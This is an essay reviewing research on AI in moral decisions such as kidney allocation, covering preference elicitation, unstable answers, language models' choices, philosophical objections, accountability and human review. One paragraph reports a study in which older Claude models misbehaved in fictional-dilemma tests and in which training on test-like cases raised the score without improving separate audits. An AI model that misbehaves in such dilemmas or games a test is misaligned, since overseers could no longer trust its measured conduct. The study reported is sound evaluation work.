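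The team also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from the modelling. When the team trained models on answers generated from a fixed rule, those models agreed on only 89 percent of pairs, because sixty answers are too few to model even a perfectly consistent person accurately.

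Unstable answers also distort a group's priorities less than they distort a model of one person. Suppose 60 percent of people really favour one patient, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14 percent of the time at random. That patient would still get about 57 percent of the votes and so keep the higher ranking, which was what mattered in the kidney exchange simulations. A 53 to 47 majority is much less secure. Boerstler and colleagues concluded that studies should not be the basis for policies on such grave matters unless they check whether people's answers change.

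*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a bigger study, supports the main finding. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable.

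Some changes may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. An AI system should follow the change only if they had thought harder, but a record of their choices looks the same either way. Keswani and colleagues think researchers will have to ask people for their reasons.

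### What a choice between two patients leaves out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in ways that a simple points system would miss. One cared whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". A points system that adds the same amount for each child would misrepresent this view. Others thought children should count only if they were young, so the weight they gave to having children depended on the children's ages. Four people changed their opinions while explaining them, and six were unsure of their judgments.

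A more basic problem is that someone can have views about a whole policy that no single choice reveals. A respondent might give the kidney to the 30-year-old in any one case but be appalled by a rule that always passed over the old. Asked about one pair at a time, this person would answer exactly like someone who wants the young to win every time. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that choices between pairs can't even reveal whether some priorities of this kind exist, so asking more such questions wouldn't help.

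Flanigan and Si also criticize surveys that force people to choose. People may hesitate because they don't care, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or because they care a great deal about both sides, as when it will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers. A forced choice hides both kinds of hesitation. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided often reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

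Researchers can avoid the problem with whole policies by asking people about the policies' results. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare heart transplant systems by six outcomes. These included the years of life gained per donated heart, survival on the waiting list and the share of disadvantaged patients who got a transplant. Someone who worries that a policy neglects a particular group can express that in these comparisons if the researchers have included an outcome for that group.

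After people had answered about 40 questions each, a simple weighted sum predicted 75.8 percent of their answers to ten further questions, or 80 percent excluding questions they found too close to call. Among the 13 people who had also explained their choices in writing, the weighted sum was right 82.3 percent of the time. Language models that read the explanations were right at most 79.2 percent of the time. So a weighted sum can be a fair approximation of people's choices, even though the interviews show that many people don't think in points.

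Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to pursue the average of these priorities. In a simulation using 2019 data, it achieved 95 percent of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the existing American policy. Because value was measured by the 26 respondents' own priorities, the results show that a computer can pursue such priorities well once it has them, but not that the priorities are right.

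### Asking a language model instead

Foundation models can be used without running a survey first. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared several models' choices with people's, partly using the eight profiles from the kidney exchange study. The models' top two and bottom two profiles matched those of the 289 respondents. For the four in between, many models gave more weight to drinking and less to age than people did. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. The models also matched people's choices on the easy cases from Boerstler and colleagues, but often differed from the majority on the contested ones.

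In another set of cases, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority's choice, while each model went against its own usual choice in between 0.2 and 6 percent of its answers. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues regard this decisiveness as a failure to represent human disagreement. That failure would be serious in a model that advises a committee, which needs to know when a case is contested. It is less clearly serious in a system that makes the decision, because treating similar patients alike is part of what people want from a policy. The tie-breaking program in the kidney exchange study is just as decisive.

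Further training on 3,960 human decisions made the models better at predicting people's choices. One model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models also started flipping coins, but mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. All the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may choose differently.

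A model could also be trained to give ethical advice, rather than only on people's decisions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score there, but not in separate audits of its behaviour. The experiments measured how a model itself behaves, not whether it would rank kidney patients as people do. Still, they suggest that a model trained only on thousands of choices between patients might learn to imitate those choices and little else.

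## The case for keeping moral decisions with people

Even a system that had learned people's priorities perfectly would not satisfy everyone. Some philosophers hold that a machine cannot make a moral decision, however good its answers are. Others think engineers should build safe machines and stop trying to build moral ones. A more practical objection is that people should avoid creating situations where only a machine can decide.

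### Whether a machine can make a moral decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows the advice and sleeps easily that night.

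Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, although nobody would object if Adam had used an app to work out his mortgage payments. A correct mortgage calculation is equally good whoever does it, but Adam has to decide about his own father, and if he regrets the decision, the remorse will be his. The value of moral advice also depends partly on who gives it, since someone who has faced a similar choice can help in a way that a stranger using the same words cannot. A machine has never faced such a choice and cannot feel remorse, so in Sparrow's view nothing it decides is a decision *for it*. He also objects to training machines on people's moral judgments, because majorities can be wrong, as they were about slavery.

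Conitzer could accept most of this. His argument needs only a system whose choices trade off people's welfare, and a program that breaks ties between kidney patients does that without feeling anything. Sparrow grants that AI systems will act in ethically charged situations and that their choices may have better or worse consequences. Adam's case is also unusually personal. An official whose father was on the kidney waiting list would have to stand aside, because people generally want the allocation of organs not to depend on who is in charge that day. In that respect, organ allocation resembles the mortgage more than Sparrow allows.

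The philosopher Jen Semler disagrees with Sparrow about what is possible in principle, arguing in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that something with no conscious experience could still act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. But Semler also argues, in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that they behave, as the wind does, without acting. On this view, it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them even when their answers are reliable.

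The thesis illustrates this with Camilla, an executive who must fire one of two employees and has no time to choose between them. She can delegate the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system, and Semler stipulates that both are accurate and can give good reasons. Suppose Fabiana, one of the employees, is fired and thinks it was a mistake. If the assistant manager chose her, he may have wronged her and she can demand an apology or compensation, whereas an AI system would only have harmed her, as a storm might. Semler thinks Fabiana has then lost something, because her right to a fair decision means little if the decision-maker can neither respect nor violate it.

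One could answer that Camilla wronged Fabiana by handing the decision to an algorithm. Semler replies that this misidentifies the wrong, since Fabiana is complaining about an unfair dismissal and Camilla would be answerable only for using the algorithm. The reply is not convincing. If a landlord bills a tenant from a faulty meter, the tenant can complain about the overcharge itself, and the landlord owes the money back. Likewise, Camilla's company fired Fabiana and owed her a fair decision, whatever it used to make it.

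This answer does not resolve a concern about respect. The philosopher Susienka argues that judges and doctors who outsource high-stakes decisions risk degrading the people they decide about, even if the AI always agrees with human experts, because nobody has borne the moral weight of the decision. A defendant can reasonably want a judge to think about the case before imposing a prison sentence. The concern matters most where people could decide the cases themselves, as in criminal justice, on a health hotline that uses AI to save money, or in Camilla's case, where a competent assistant manager was available. It matters less in kidney exchange, where nobody can search through the possible matchings by hand.

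### Safe machines and moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reject all the usual arguments for building robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their AI example is Corti, a system that lives depend on. It monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but the operator makes the decisions.

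If a machine might hurt people, its makers can add safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to calling such machines "moral", because the word encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them. They also doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than people. Consistency is a benefit only if the machine is consistently right, and checking that requires a moral standard that nobody has agreed on. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

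Safety features work well when they protect people without making anyone else less safe, as a lawnmower guard does. But a self-driving car that must either brake or swerve will endanger someone either way, and calling the car safe doesn't settle whose danger should count for more. Safety is also no basis for choosing between two patients who could both safely receive the same kidney. Conitzer ends his essay by warning against ignoring the moral component of such decisions.

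Even Corti involves a trade-off. Someone has to decide how strong the signs of a heart attack must be before it alerts the operator. If the threshold is too high, Corti will miss heart attacks, and if it is too low, ambulances may go to people who don't need them while others wait. Sparrow, a critic of moral machines, says that a similar trade-off in medical diagnosis is essentially ethical. People can set the threshold in advance, so Corti itself doesn't have to reason about ethics. But the operator who takes the call may never know that someone made this choice.

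The dispute is partly about words. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, count a machine as implicitly ethical if its makers designed it to avoid unethical consequences. Many machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call safe fit that description. The kidney program with learned priorities is harder to classify because it ranks patients on moral grounds without reasoning about why those grounds matter.

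### Avoiding the decision

Another way to keep moral decisions with people is to limit where machines operate. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that although nobody can reliably predict AlphaGo's next move, this is harmless because the program can only play the board game Go. Sparrow thinks high enough stakes may be a strong reason not to use AI at all. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026), a podcast interview with Ben Byford, Semler says companies can either deploy systems that cannot truly reason morally and accept the harm, or scale them back and accept that they will be less useful. Semler would reserve moral decisions for people, at least for now.

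Conitzer declines to argue about whether self-driving cars should exist. That is fair in a short essay, but it means his argument from speed applies only if we have them, so someone could accept the argument and still want to ban the cars.

Whether avoiding automated moral decisions is sensible depends on what is lost and who loses it. An advertising platform that can't tell which users a gambling ad would hurt could stop showing gambling ads. It would lose some revenue, but people would have made a single decision for all users. Banning self-driving cars would leave the driving to humans, who also cause crashes. Giving up computer matching in kidney exchange would probably mean fewer transplants, which would harm patients.

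### Who answers for a bad decision

Conitzer does not discuss in his essay who is accountable when an automated moral decision goes wrong. He raises the question in his slides on *Moral AI*, using the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber in 2018 while Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. He asks whether the responsibility lay with Vasquez, the people who contributed to the AI, Uber, the government or the AI itself. He also raises the possibility of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody was responsible, but leaves the question open.

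Sparrow sees no gap in responsibility, because the designers, the users or both become responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they could not have anticipated. On this view, they should consider that responsibility before deciding to use the machine. This is harsh on an engineer who took every reasonable precaution, and hard to apply when hundreds of people worked on a system.

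The law can ease the problem by separating compensation from blame. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even if it was not at fault. If a rule made the operator of an automated system liable, victims would at least know whom to sue. The rule would not give them an explanation or a sincere apology, which Semler, in the interview with Byford, counts among the things that matter most in human decisions. An agency could appoint an official to explain contested decisions and reconsider them, but the official would need to be able and willing to change the outcome.

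### Whether human review works

Most of the safeguards in Conitzer's essay rely on human review, though he warns that it is naive to think people can always step in effectively. In his slides, he adds that people may trust AI too much, become exhausted from monitoring it, or lose their own skills. Recent experiments suggest that people may also be glad to let a machine take responsibility.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Each participant could choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. The net was the default. In the first experiment, one in ten donations was real. Instead of choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to another participant, and others could delegate it to an AI they knew almost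 nothing about. Those who could delegate to the AI did so significantly more often than those who could delegate to another participant.

Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think people who want to escape a hard choice persuade themselves that the machine would be good at making it.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people decided how much money to give someone else. Those who involved an AI in the decision gave significantly less. More generous people were more likely to involve the AI, so the difference did not arise because selfish people were keener to use it. A better explanation is that sharing the decision made it easier to keep the money.

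This evidence is indirect, because handing over a decision is different from reviewing one. But a reviewer who leaves the machine's answer in place also avoids making the choice. Earlier research that Hüholt and Szech cite found that people do not correct a machine's decision when it benefits them. Choosing reviewers who gain nothing from the decisions they check would help more than better training in spotting errors, which won't solve that problem. An agency should not, for example, reward reviewers for the money its refusals save.

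In his talks, Conitzer uses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning, quoting a Politico report. The Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to create risk profiles and look for benefit fraud, which came to light in 2019. They penalised families on suspicion alone, based on the system's risk indicators. Tens of thousands of families, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, fell into poverty because of enormous debts to the tax agency. Some victims killed themselves, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The Dutch politician Pieter Omtzigt spoke of "a total lack of checks and balances".

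On this account, the algorithm identified suspects and the authorities imposed the penalties. This is formally close to the arrangement van Wynsberghe and Robbins praise in Corti, where people decide using the machine's output, but it did not protect the families. A more accurate algorithm might have spared some of them, but people had chosen to treat suspicion as grounds for a penalty. A reviewer who accepted that policy without question could have checked a sample of cases, as Conitzer recommends, and approved every one. To catch the problem, someone had to look at what was happening to the families and have the authority to stop the whole scheme.

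### What people expect of machines and their designers

Anyone training a machine on human judgments also has to ask people the right question. People might think a machine should do what a person should do in its place, or they might hold it to different standards. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this with 1,002 US adults in August 2025. In their scenario, a runaway train will kill four miners unless it is switched to a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four versions and judged either a repairman, a robot, a robot "programmed by the company's engineers", or the engineers who program the robot.

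| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert the train, or program the robot to | Should do so |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the plain robot similarly. Approval was lower when the description included the engineers, although the evidence is stronger for some comparisons than for others. On whether the robot's action was permissible, a gap as large as the one between the two robots would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time if mentioning the programmers had no effect. For the gap between the plain robot and the engineers, the figure is 5.3 percent, just above the usual cutoff of 5. On whether to divert the train, there is clearer evidence that approval was lower for both the robot with its programmers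 mentioned and the engineers than for the plain robot, but neither differs reliably from the repairman.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which people may find more troubling than a single choice. The other is that people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written reasons suggest that this second objection probably doesn't explain much of the drop for the engineers. Only 5.6 percent of answers about the engineers objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6 percent about the plain robot and 12.4 percent about the robot with its programmers mentioned.

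The difference between the two robots is odd, because every robot has programmers. The two versions describe much the same situation, so people who approve of one should approve of the other. Judgments of the version that mentions the programmers are arguably better informed, because that version includes a fact the other leaves out.

This matters for preference elicitation because the kidney survey asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, but the program applied their answers as a rule. People might answer differently if researchers asked how engineers should program the exchange. A clear majority favoured diverting the train in all four versions of that case, so a machine that followed the majority would divert it whichever question its designers had asked. But a shift of eight percentage points would reverse a 53 to 47 majority like the one in the contested kidney case.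 Allocating a kidney doesn't require killing a patient, though, so the shift may be smaller or absent there. Chen and Xie also didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data, which might affect how strictly people judge them.

### What public acceptance can show

People seem more comfortable with AI when somebody else has already settled the moral question. Earlier research found that consumers generally resist AI as a moral decision maker. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge AI that enforces existing moral rules, such as a clothing company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. Across five studies, people rated AI more positively than humans in this role because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives. This fits Conitzer's point that nobody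 can bribe an AI system.

A kidney exchange could likewise present its program as enforcing priorities that people have set. But almost everyone agrees that forced labour is wrong, whereas people disagree about how much a patient's age should matter. Patients who lose out may well feel that the program decided against them.

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the participants' wish for oversight doesn't show that it would work.

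Acceptance also depends on a person's role in the decision. The participants in Hüholt and Szech's experiments faced a hard choice they could hand off. Hüholt and Szech also describe a study of a fictional layoff, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than those deciding for someone else. Those affected by the decisions people made on their own behalf preferred a human decision maker. An employer's enthusiasm for automation is therefore poor evidence of what employees would accept.

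Even wide acceptance wouldn't show that automation is justified. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that phone users' acceptance of location tracking doesn't make the tracking acceptable. Rejection doesn't show that automation is unjustified either, since people sometimes refuse to rely on algorithms that outperform humans. But acceptance can affect how much good a system does. A kidney exchange depends on willing donors. If they stay away because they distrust how it chooses patients, fewer patients will get kidneys, however fair the method is.
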